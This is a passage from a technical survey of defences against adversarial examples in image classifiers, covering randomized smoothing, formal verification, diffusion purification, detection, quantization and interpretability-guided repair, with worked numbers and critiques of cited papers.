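An adversarially trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one, but its robustness has only been measured by testing, and a stronger attack may lower it. Some other defences come with a proof of robustness, and others clean or screen each input before the classifier sees it. Most of these defences run as inputs arrive, so they add delay. A face-recognition gate may have half a second to check each person, while a service that scans stored files overnight has hours.

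### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen and colleagues' certified ImageNet classifier uses randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier with an L2 guarantee around an existing one, the base classifier. The designer picks a noise level σ. For each input, the method then works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
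2. Run the base classifier on each copy and count the votes for each class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that the base classifier gives the winning answer on a fresh noisy copy.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer against every change with an L2 norm smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 1.16.

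The guarantee works because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. Moving the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. The worst possible base classifier is wrong on exactly those copies that lie furthest in the attacker's direction. For that classifier, a change of length δ lowers the winning share of the vote from p to

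Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ).

In the example, a change of length 1.0 lowers the share from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. The share reaches 50% when δ equals R. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone. Their proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the method works with networks of any size or design.

### How many copies a certificate needs

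The method estimates the vote from a finite number of copies, so the lower bound p has a small chance α of being wrong. If all n copies agree, the best available bound is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and 100 copies, p is 0.933, because a classifier that gives the winning answer 93.3% of the time would still give it for all 100 copies once in a thousand tries.

The table gives certified radii for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The times assume that the copies run one after another, at one millisecond each.

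| Copies | Time | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 s | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1 s | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 100 s | 1.91 | 0.63 |

Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies the computation by 100. The certified radius grows by 55% when the vote is unanimous, but by only about 13% when 90% of the votes agree, and even unlimited copies would then certify a radius of no more than 0.64. Very large samples are therefore mainly useful for certifying large radii on inputs where the vote is nearly unanimous.

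Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the winning class and a separate 100,000 to compute the bound. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on estimating certified radii with less computation, describes methods that use fewer copies for easy inputs and more for ambiguous ones. These methods reduce the average computation but still run the network many times on each input.

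### Predicting without certifying

An operator who needs only the smoothed classifier's answer, not a radius for each input, can use far fewer copies. The prediction procedure returns the class with the most votes if its lead is statistically clear, and otherwise abstains. It has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 copies, was correct on 65% of the images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies it took 15 seconds, was correct on 69% and abstained on 1%. Most of the extra abstentions at 100 copies were on images that it would have misclassified anyway.

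A developer can therefore certify a test set once, before deployment, and afterwards run only the prediction step, which takes little computation. The operator then knows what share of inputs like those in the test set resists attack, but not whether a particular input does. Cohen and colleagues also point out that an attacker can alter an image, while staying within the certified radius, so that two classes split the vote almost evenly and the prediction step abstains. At a gate that sends abstentions to a human guard, an attacker could use this to create a queue with little effort.

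### More noise, less accuracy

The radius is proportional to σ, so more noise allows larger certificates, though it also hides more of the image. Developers train the base classifier on noisy images to limit the loss of accuracy, but Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show that much of the loss remains.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.25 | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 |
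|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% |

The zeros come from the limit on the number of copies. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the largest radius is 3.81σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25, so that classifier can't certify anything at 1.0. A designer should choose σ only after fixing the budget. For a radius of 0.5, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 increases certified accuracy by one point but reduces clean accuracy by eleven.

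These certificates give only weak guarantees under the L-infinity norm. An L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 covers every change of up to about 2.3 brightness levels in each colour channel of each pixel. Covering the usual 8 levels requires a radius of 1.74, and even at 1.5 the best of the four classifiers certifies only 14% of the images.

Certified accuracy can also be well below the accuracy measured under attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a network intrusion detector and reports measured robust accuracy up to 30 points above certified accuracy. The paper attributes the difference to a cautious bound computed from only 200 copies. Part of the difference probably comes from the attack, which the testers built against a different model and then transferred. A stronger attack might lower the measured accuracy and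 narrow the gap.

### Certificates that hold only on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces computation by weakening the guarantee. Its method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's highest class score on a single noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. ProxC sets the threshold using a few unlabelled inputs held back from training. Over many future inputs, at most a chosen share (5% in the main ImageNet experiment) should pass the test after an attacker has changed the prediction.

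The threshold must include a margin for the attack. The simpler of the two calibration rules uses the smoothing formula to convert the 5% limit under attack into a stricter limit on the unattacked calibration inputs. For σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, this limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or about 2.7%.

Their results on ImageNet at that radius are below. An L2 budget of 0.14 is enough to change one pixel value by about 36 levels.

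| Method | Guarantee | Inputs certified | Network passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | For each input | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | On average | 56.11% | 51 |
| ProxC, then smoothing if it rejects | On average | 72.35% | 829 |

Fifty of the 51 passes choose the label, and one does the certifying. The combined method certifies more inputs than ProxC alone, but about 40% of them still go through the full certificate. At one millisecond per pass, those inputs take around two seconds, so the combination reduces average computation but doesn't shorten the longest waits.

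The weaker guarantee fits some threat models poorly. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that it doesn't hold for any particular input, class or group, and that the unattacked inputs must come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A malware author can write many files and submit whichever one gets through, so an average over ordinary traffic is weak evidence about that file. ProxC suits an operator whose attackers alter inputs they didn't choose, such as photographs uploaded by other people.

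### Formal verification by bound propagation

A formal verifier works through the network's arithmetic, without noise or voting, and calculates a lower and an upper bound for every internal value. These bounds hold for all the inputs the attacker could produce. If they guarantee that the correct class scores higher than every other class, the verifier has proved that none of those inputs can change the answer.

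Suppose a network has one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and two ReLU units, a = ReLU(x + 1) and b = ReLU(x). Its score is a − b + 0.5, and a positive score gives the correct class. Simple interval bounds put a between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so the score could be as low as 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the proof fails. The true minimum is 0.5. The interval bound is too low because it combines the smallest a with the largest b, although a is 0 only at x = −1, where b is also 0.

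Linear bound propagation avoids this by bounding each unit with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, a equals x + 1 and b is at most (x + 1)/2. The score is therefore at least (x + 1)/2 + 0.5, which is never below 0.5, so the proof succeeds.

In a deep network, the errors from approximating each ReLU with straight lines build up from layer to layer. When the resulting bounds are too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an undecided unit, one whose input could be positive or negative, and treats the two cases separately. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so it no longer needs an approximation. The property holds if the verifier can prove every case. Thirty undecided units could produce more than a billion cases, although with tight bounds the verifier can often settle whole groups at once.

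The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps on graphics processors. It won the 2025 and 2026 editions of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool settled 2,575 main-track problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. These counts don't measure certified accuracy, because problem setters often leave out images that simple methods can verify.

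The competition's networks show what sizes of network and attack verification can handle. The CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights each and a clean accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10, and the attacker's budget is only 1/255. One network has 138 million weights, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. For comparison, the robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bartoldson's scaling study had up to 316 million weights and faced a budget of 8/255.

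A limit of 100 seconds per image rules out most run-time use. Verification is much more practical for small networks with few inputs, because a developer can prove a property over a whole region of inputs before deployment, which adds no delay at run time. One of the competition's oldest problem sets, ACAS Xu, contains networks that generate turning advice for aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 units, and the 2025 time limit was 116 seconds per property.

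Some networks can also verify each image in a single pass, but they are less accurate. Zargarbashi and colleagues quote one with a certified accuracy of 35.0% on ImageNet, compared with 56.08% for smoothing with 2,000 passes, though the architectures differ. Better comparisons are scarce. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on certified robustness, notes that VNN-COMP covers neither randomized smoothing nor methods that bound how fast a network's output can change. It recommends that researchers report time, memory and how much of the work can run in parallel.

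Even a correct proof may not describe the deployed network exactly, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real hardware rounds. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In response, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter rules that require every counterexample to be checked in one fixed software environment. This makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't show how a borderline case would behave on other hardware. A developer who relies on a proof should leave a margin between the proven score and the decision boundary.

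### Purifying inputs with diffusion models

Purification is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier, so the classifier needs no retraining. The usual tool is a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, which adds random noise to the input, removes it with the diffusion model and passes the result to the classifier.

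Choosing the amount of noise is again a compromise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, while too much makes the model lose the picture's content and possibly restore something else.

DiffPure's developers say it is too slow for real-time tasks because its running time is proportional to the amount of noise it has to remove. If removal takes 100 steps of 20 milliseconds each, the classifier can't start for two seconds. Smoothing can process its noisy copies of an image in parallel, but each denoising step in DiffPure needs the result of the previous one, so extra hardware speeds up the processing of a single image much less.

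The developers reported large gains over adversarial training, including under AutoAttack and attacks with substitute gradients, but such results are hard to trust for this kind of defence. A gradient-based attacker must compute the gradient through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, and the gradient may shrink to almost nothing or grow uncontrollably. The random noise also changes the answer from run to run. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier automated attacks to these obstacles. An attack designed to overcome them succeeded against diffusion-based purifiers, so part of their apparent robustness came from weak testing. A designer should treat purification as untested until an attack on the whole chain, including denoising, has failed.

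### Detecting and rejecting attacks

A system can reject suspicious inputs and leave the others to an ordinary classifier, which seems easier than classifying every input correctly. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten proposed detectors and found that the properties they looked for were not inherent to adversarial examples. Many failed even against attackers who didn't know which detector was in use.

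Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that there is a general reason to doubt strong detection claims. He calls a detector robust on an input if it classifies the unattacked version correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within a distance ε. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

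1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within a distance ε/2 for another input that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2 and the detector rejects the result. The original image is within the search distance and the detector accepts it, so the search will find an accepted input. That input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance, the detector accepts only inputs that it labels correctly, so the label is right.

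The search is intractable for a deep network, so the construction cannot serve as a defence, but it can be used to check published claims. It would turn a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 into a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, whereas the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

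One objection is that a slow classifier of this kind might exist even though no fast one does. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no more training data than the detector, and that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. Later results support his argument fairly well, since training on generated images has produced some of the largest gains in robustness, but it is a judgement about the evidence and not part of the proof.

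The theorem also implies that any limit on classifiers applies to detectors at twice the perturbation budget. In Tsipras's model, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be robust on at most 19% of inputs at a budget of 0.06. A detector with the same clean accuracy can therefore be robust on at most 19% of inputs at a budget of 0.12.

Rejection can still be worthwhile because it can double the perturbation budget that a system withstands. Tramèr also shows the reverse construction, which turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. A certified classifier can approximate this detector by rejecting every input it fails to certify. Clean accuracy then falls to about the certified accuracy, because the system also rejects ordinary inputs that it cannot certify.

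Somebody has to deal with the rejected inputs. If a service receives 100,000 files a day and rejects 2% of the harmless ones, its staff have around 2,000 false alarms to review each day. Rejection works better in a payment system that can request a second proof of identity than in a vehicle that has to act at once.

### Quantization and pruning

While these defences add computation, engineers also shrink the network itself to cut delay, which can change how it responds to attack. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) defines quantization as converting high-precision numbers into a small set of low-precision ones, such as 8-bit or 4-bit integers. In its scheme, the step between neighbouring levels is the largest absolute weight in a layer divided by 2^(Q−1) − 1, where Q is the number of bits. If the largest absolute weight is 1, the step is about 0.008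 with 8 bits and 0.14 with 4.

Some systems round only the weights, which saves memory but leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Others also round the values passed between layers, which can either erase a small change or amplify it. With a rounding step of 0.143, an attacker who moves a value from 0.16 to 0.20 has no effect, because both round to 0.143. But moving it from 0.21 to 0.22 changes the rounded value from 0.143 to 0.286, which is about 14 times the original change.

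The experimental results are similarly mixed. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) cites studies in which quantization improved resistance to attack, others in which it amplified the attacker's changes from layer to layer, and one in which robustness varied irregularly with the number of bits. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), low-bit ResNet-34 networks on ImageNet withstood small pixel changes better than higher-precision ones, but their accuracy fell faster as the attack grew stronger. Quantization gave little protection against adversarial patches, which change one area of the image heavily, and patches made for one precision also worked at others. In *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025), language models for writing code handled slightly altered requests better after quantization. The paper suggests that the rounding acts as a mild form of regularization,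 which is plausible, but its evidence does not test this explanation.

Favourable robustness results for quantized networks need care because rounding can cause gradient masking. One study found that 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones, but *Breaking TinyML* (2026) criticises it for using existing attacks without adapting them to the hardware. An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger that works only after quantization, so tests of the full-precision network can miss it. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) tries to remove this threat.

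Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant, usually by setting them to zero, and often retrains the rest. It saves time only if the hardware can skip the zeros or if whole units are removed. There is less evidence on how pruning affects robustness. The robust transformer of Wang, Ding and Wang lost about four points of accuracy under PGD when they removed a random 5% of its weights, though retraining would probably recover some of that loss. Robust networks need more capacity than ordinary ones, so pruning that leaves clean accuracy intact may still reduce robust accuracy. Combining pruning with quantization adds to the risk, since one study cited in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* found that networks with few connections tolerate quantization less well.

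An operator can use the time saved by quantization to run a defence. The guarantee from randomized smoothing holds for any base classifier, so a developer can certify the quantized network directly. If quantization halves the time per pass, the operator can classify 2,000 noisy copies of an input per second instead of 1,000, and a unanimous vote at σ = 0.5 then certifies a radius of 1.35 instead of 1.23. A formal proof for the full-precision network, however, doesn't apply to the quantized one, so the developer has to run the verifier again.

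| Defence | Type of assurance | Accuracy cost | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Tested by attack | 7.6 points on average on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against a matched architecture | None |
| Smoothing, prediction only | Statistical, with no radius for the individual input | 65% correct and 12% abstentions on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 | 100 passes, 0.15 s |
| Smoothing with certificate | Proof under L2, with a 0.1% chance of error | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 83% to 47% as σ rises from 0.12 to 1.00 | About 100,000 passes, 15 s on CIFAR-10 and 110 s on ImageNet |
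| ProxC alone | At most 5% false approvals on average | Certifies 56% of ImageNet inputs, compared with 70% for smoothing | 51 passes |
| Formal verification | Proof, usually assuming exact arithmetic | None directly, but limits the size and design of the network | Up to 100 s per image in competition, or none for properties proved in advance |
| Diffusion purification | Tested by attack, and early tests were too weak | Depends on the noise level | Many denoising steps in sequence, too slow for real-time use |
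| Detection and rejection | Tested by attack, unless it rejects whatever it can't certify | Every ordinary input it rejects | The detector's own computation, plus review of rejected inputs |
| Quantization or pruning | None, so the compressed network needs its own tests | Often small on clean inputs, unpredictable under attack | Negative if the hardware can use the savings |

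## Using interpretability tools to find and repair weaknesses

An engineer can apply all of these defences without knowing why a particular network fails. Interpretability tools could allow a more targeted approach, in which the engineer finds the features that an attacker exploits and trains the network to stop using them. There is good evidence that networks trained to resist attack are easier to interpret, but much weaker evidence that making a network easier to interpret also makes it robust.

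### Robust networks have more readable gradients

The gradient map of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like noise. When Tsipras and colleagues drew the same maps for adversarially trained networks, the bright pixels matched features a person would notice in the picture. They suggest that because people ignore tiny pixel changes, a network trained to ignore them too will use features more like those people use.

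In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) replaced this visual comparison with a measurement. They defined robustness at an image as the L2 distance to the nearest image that the network classifies differently, and alignment as how closely the gradient resembles the image.

For a linear classifier without a constant term, the two are the same number. The score is x · w, the sum of the inputs times their weights, and its gradient is w everywhere. The shortest route to the decision boundary runs along w, and each unit of distance changes the score by ‖w‖, the L2 norm of the weights. The distance is therefore

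|x · w| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos(angle between x and w)|.

An image of two pixels with values 3 and 4 has norm 5. If a linear classifier has weights (4, −3), the image lies on its decision boundary. With weights (1, 0), the image is a distance of 3 from the boundary. With weights (3, 4), which point in the same direction as the image, the distance is 5, the largest possible value. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so the classifier can be more robust at an image only if its gradient looks more like that image.

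A constant term breaks the equality, because it moves the boundary without changing the gradient. In a ReLU network with no constant terms, doubling the input doubles every score, so a linear estimate of the distance still equals the alignment. Real networks have constant terms, so Etmann and colleagues tested the relation on networks of varying robustness. On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness under every attack they used. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off.

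Alignment also differs slightly from interpretability. The black pixels around a handwritten digit have the value 0, so they add nothing to x · w, even though a blank area may distinguish a 3 from an 8. A gradient that copied a whole photograph would have the highest possible alignment but wouldn't show which part of the photograph mattered.

### Why the maps are sparse

Most pixels in the gradient maps of robust networks are close to zero. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the norm that limits the attacks used in training. An L-infinity attack damages a linear classifier in proportion to the sum of its absolute weights, so adversarial training penalises that sum and favours a few large weights over many small ones.

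Suppose two input values carry signals of strength 1 and 0.5, and the classifier's weights must satisfy w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) have the smallest absolute sum, 1. The weights (0.8, 0.4) add up to 1.2 and would give the attacker a 20% larger shift. An L2 attacker instead gets a larger shift from (1, 0), because the shift then depends on the L2 norm, which is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.89 for (0.8, 0.4). Training against L2 attacks therefore does not push the weaker input's weight to zero.

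Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem concerns a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit where the network and the training set grow and the budget shrinks to zero. In line with the theorem, much deeper networks trained with larger L-infinity budgets had sparser gradients on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Neither stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) nor L2 adversarial training had this effect on CIFAR-10, so sparse maps seem to reflect the type of attack used in training rather than robustness in general.

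Even small training budgets made the gradients sparser, and clean accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. A designer who mainly wants sparser gradient maps may therefore lose little accuracy, but adversarial training still takes extra computation.

### Do readable gradients cause robustness?

One way to find out is to train a network for smooth gradients directly and then attack it. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, did this with input-gradient regularization, which minimises

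L(x, y) + λ‖∇L(x, y)‖²,

where L is the usual loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A small change δ alters the loss by about ∇L · δ, so an attacker gains little where the gradient is small. Training has to differentiate through the gradient calculation, which takes extra computation, but it doesn't need a multi-step attack.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in many fonts. The regularized networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, and at large perturbation budgets they generally did better than networks trained on one-step attacks. However, the researchers acknowledge that the regularized networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", which are the most important test of a defence.

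The penalty limits the slope of the loss only at the training images, so the loss can still rise steeply a short distance away. The same experiments also tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's softened output probabilities. This caused gradient masking, and on two of the three datasets the one-step attack usually returned the image unchanged. The apparent robustness disappeared when the perturbations came from a different network.

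The gradient penalty does have some value. Etmann and colleagues used the same penalty to produce networks of varying robustness, and measured that robustness using attacks with full access to each network. But the penalty changes both how the network responds to small perturbations and how its gradient map looks, so neither experiment shows that readability itself gives protection. A readable map at one image is only weak evidence of how the network behaves across the rest of the perturbation budget.

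Some explanation methods average the gradients of many nearby images to remove noise. Ross and Doshi-Velez warn that this may conceal the network's sensitivity to background pixels, which an attacker can exploit. Engineers looking for weaknesses should therefore also check the raw gradients.

### Superposition

Gradient maps show which pixels matter, but they don't explain why deep networks are so sensitive to many small changes at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this sensitivity comes from how networks store features.

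Here a feature is a direction in a layer's activations that might stand for something like fur or wheels. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more than 20 by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature makes others look slightly active, but the network can learn thresholds that remove small false signals.

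Suppose the direction for "dog" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 other features. In an ordinary picture, two of them are active at strength 1, which adds a false signal of 0.2 to "dog", and a threshold of 0.2 removes it. An attacker could activate all 50 at strength 0.1. Each adds 0.01, but together they add 0.5, which exceeds the threshold by 0.3. Many small effects add up the same way in a linear classifier.

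Gorton and Lewis first tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features are, the more of them the network stores in superposition. Across 30 networks with features of varying rarity, those with more superposition were more vulnerable to an L2 attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. When the researchers trained the toy networks adversarially, superposition fell. In one comparison, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

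The features in a full-sized network can't be counted directly, so the experiments on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet measured the error of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. Its error should be larger when more features overlap, and it was smaller for the more robust networks. Attacked images also activated more features. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated an average of 126 features, and images attacked with PGD activated 351.

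These experiments show that superposition can cause vulnerability in the toy networks. They don't show how much of the vulnerability of real networks it explains, because Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition in a real network without changing other things too. The autoencoder's error would be smaller if a robust network's activations varied mainly along a few directions, since any method could then compress them more accurately, though Gorton and Lewis know of no cause except lower superposition. Superposition also can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, since the logistic regression model that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked has no hidden features to overlap.

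If superposition turns out to be a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, making a network robust will unavoidably reduce what it can store, because overlapping features let a network perform like a larger one. This would fit the finding of Mądry and colleagues that robust networks need more capacity. The explanation does not yet give defenders a new repair, because adversarial training was the only method Gorton and Lewis used to reduce superposition in a given task.

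Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, also looked inside robust networks, using a design whose on/off switches depend linearly on the input. Each switch has a flat boundary in input space, and an attack works by pushing the input across enough of these boundaries. On two datasets of small greyscale images, adversarial training moved many of the boundaries further from the data, and attacks flipped fewer switches. Rao and colleagues clearly describe what adversarial training changes, but they didn't use this to repair a network.

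### A repair loop guided by LIME

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, do attempt a repair. Their method uses LIME to find features that a network shouldn't rely on, and it works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Run LIME on its predictions to score each input feature.
3. Flag a feature as spurious if its score or its gradient is high but a separate reference network gives it little importance, or if its LIME score varies a lot when the input changes slightly.
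4. Set the flagged features to zero in the training images, and add a penalty on the network's gradients for those features.
5. Retrain on a mixture of ordinary images and images attacked with the one-step method, then return to step 2 until the results settle.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness levels), the repaired ResNet-18 was 71.41% accurate under PGD attacks, compared with 44.06% for the unrepaired one. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 41.96% and 23.06%.

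It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from LIME. The loop includes adversarial training, which improves robustness by itself, and Wang and colleagues report no results for adversarial training alone. They describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal but give no figure for it, and they don't report how much computation the loop used. If LIME used 1,000 altered copies of each image, explaining the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once would take 50 million forward passes, as many as 1,000 epochs of ordinary training.

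The evaluation used FGSM, a one-step attack, and PGD, but not AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, and some of the results look wrong. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the repaired network was about 90% accurate under FGSM at a budget of 0.01. On the original images, which should be easier, it was 72.59% accurate under the same attack. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. On foggy images, accuracy under FGSM stayed near 57% as the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.03, while accuracy under PGD fell from 34.31% to 2.01%. A network that had overfitted to FGSM would behave this way.

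The theoretical argument also has a gap. Its lower bound on the change an attacker needs leaves out the flagged features because each has a small gradient, but small gradients add up. If 1,000 flagged features each have a gradient of 0.02, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can use them to shift the score by about 0.63.

### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, build the explanation into the training loss instead of repairing the network afterwards. They use Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map of the image regions that raise the score of a class. Their loss adds three terms to the usual one:

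- A stability term makes the network's output and heat map similar for an image and its attacked version.
- An alignment term makes the heat map resemble a guide map of the regions that ought to matter.
- A blending term trains the network on mixtures of two images from the same class, and also favours small heat maps.

Drawing guide maps by hand takes a lot of work, so Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image instead. This substitute is crude because it marks bright areas as important. In a photograph of a black dog in front of a white wall, it would mark the wall as more important than the dog. Human-labelled guides worked better. On SUN09, one of the photograph collections in the tests, they raised clean accuracy from 39.04% to 45.44% for a network trained on a different collection.

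Chen and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, four of general photographs and four of wildlife camera images. They also removed parts of the loss to see what each contributed. The averages below, calculated from their results, leave out the easiest dataset, Caltech101, where accuracy under attack was above 97% with or without the alignment term. The attack is PGD with 10 steps and a budget of 0.02, or about 5 brightness levels. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the correct class's probability when the highlighted region is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only that region is kept, so lower is better.

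| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 9.5% | 37.2 | 23.2 |
| Without the stability term | 84.9% | 17.4% | 41.3 | 19.8 |
| Without the alignment term | 82.4% | 52.5% | 42.3 | 28.8 |
| Full method | 83.7% | 50.5% | 46.6 | 39.0 |

Most of the robustness comes from the stability term, the one that uses attacked images. Adding the alignment term raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. It also made the explanations better on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, although both improved on Caltech101. Chen and colleagues accept that a developer who doesn't need explanations could reasonably leave the alignment term out.

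This comparison can't show whether keeping the heat map stable helps, because the version without alignment still keeps it stable. The main comparison also leaves out plain PGD adversarial training and TRADES, so the reported 37-point gain in robust accuracy may come mostly from training on attacked images.

Chen and colleagues report a 16% increase in training time per epoch but don't name the baseline. The baseline probably isn't ordinary training, since even a one-step attack doubles the number of passes through the network.

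The evaluation used four attacks, but neither AutoAttack nor an adaptive attack. The PGD attack may also have been weak. On Caltech101 it left the undefended network with 38.51% accuracy, when a strong attack at this budget would normally reduce accuracy to near zero. AutoAttack would be easy to run because the trained network is a standard classifier with no randomness.

### Tests with planted flaws

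It is hard to tell whether an interpretability tool has found the real cause of a natural flaw, because nobody knows the cause in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting the flaws themselves. They trained 12 trojans into an ImageNet classifier, each of which makes the network give a chosen wrong answer in response to a hidden trigger. The triggers were small patches, visual styles or natural objects. Because the researchers knew the triggers, they could check whether a tool identified the right one.

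The study tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger, and the methods still often failed to highlight it. A defender looking for an unknown trigger would have a harder task, because they would have no such images. The study also tested seven feature-synthesis tools, which don't need an example of the trigger because they generate images that push the network towards a class. It measured whether people who saw these images could identify the trojan.

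Entrants in a 2024 competition set a new record on the same benchmark. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* still concluded that it is hard to help people diagnose trojans reliably. Some of the same researchers, again led by Casper, organised the competition, so it was not an independent replication.

Planted trojans are also easier to describe than many natural weaknesses. A person can name a trigger such as a patch or a fork, but may be unable to describe a non-robust feature spread thinly across thousands of pixels. A tool that finds trojans may therefore be of little use against ordinary adversarial examples.

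### How a team can tell that a tool helped

A team can run a similar test on its own model. One engineer plants flaws in copies of the model, and colleagues look for them without being told what the flaws are. Half use the tool, while the others spend the same amount of time on a simpler method, such as looking through misclassified images. The team should count false alarms as well as flaws found, because a false alarm can lead to a repair that removes a useful feature.

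Small tests can easily mislead. Suppose the group with the tool finds 8 of 12 flaws and the group without it finds 5 of 12. If the tool made no difference, a lead at least this large would occur about one time in five.

After retraining, the team should check that the repair worked by attacking the model again with new variants of the flaw and with an adaptive attack. It should also measure clean accuracy on the same test images as before. Finally, it should compare the repaired model with one that received plain adversarial training, using as much computation as the whole repair took, including the computation spent on explanations.

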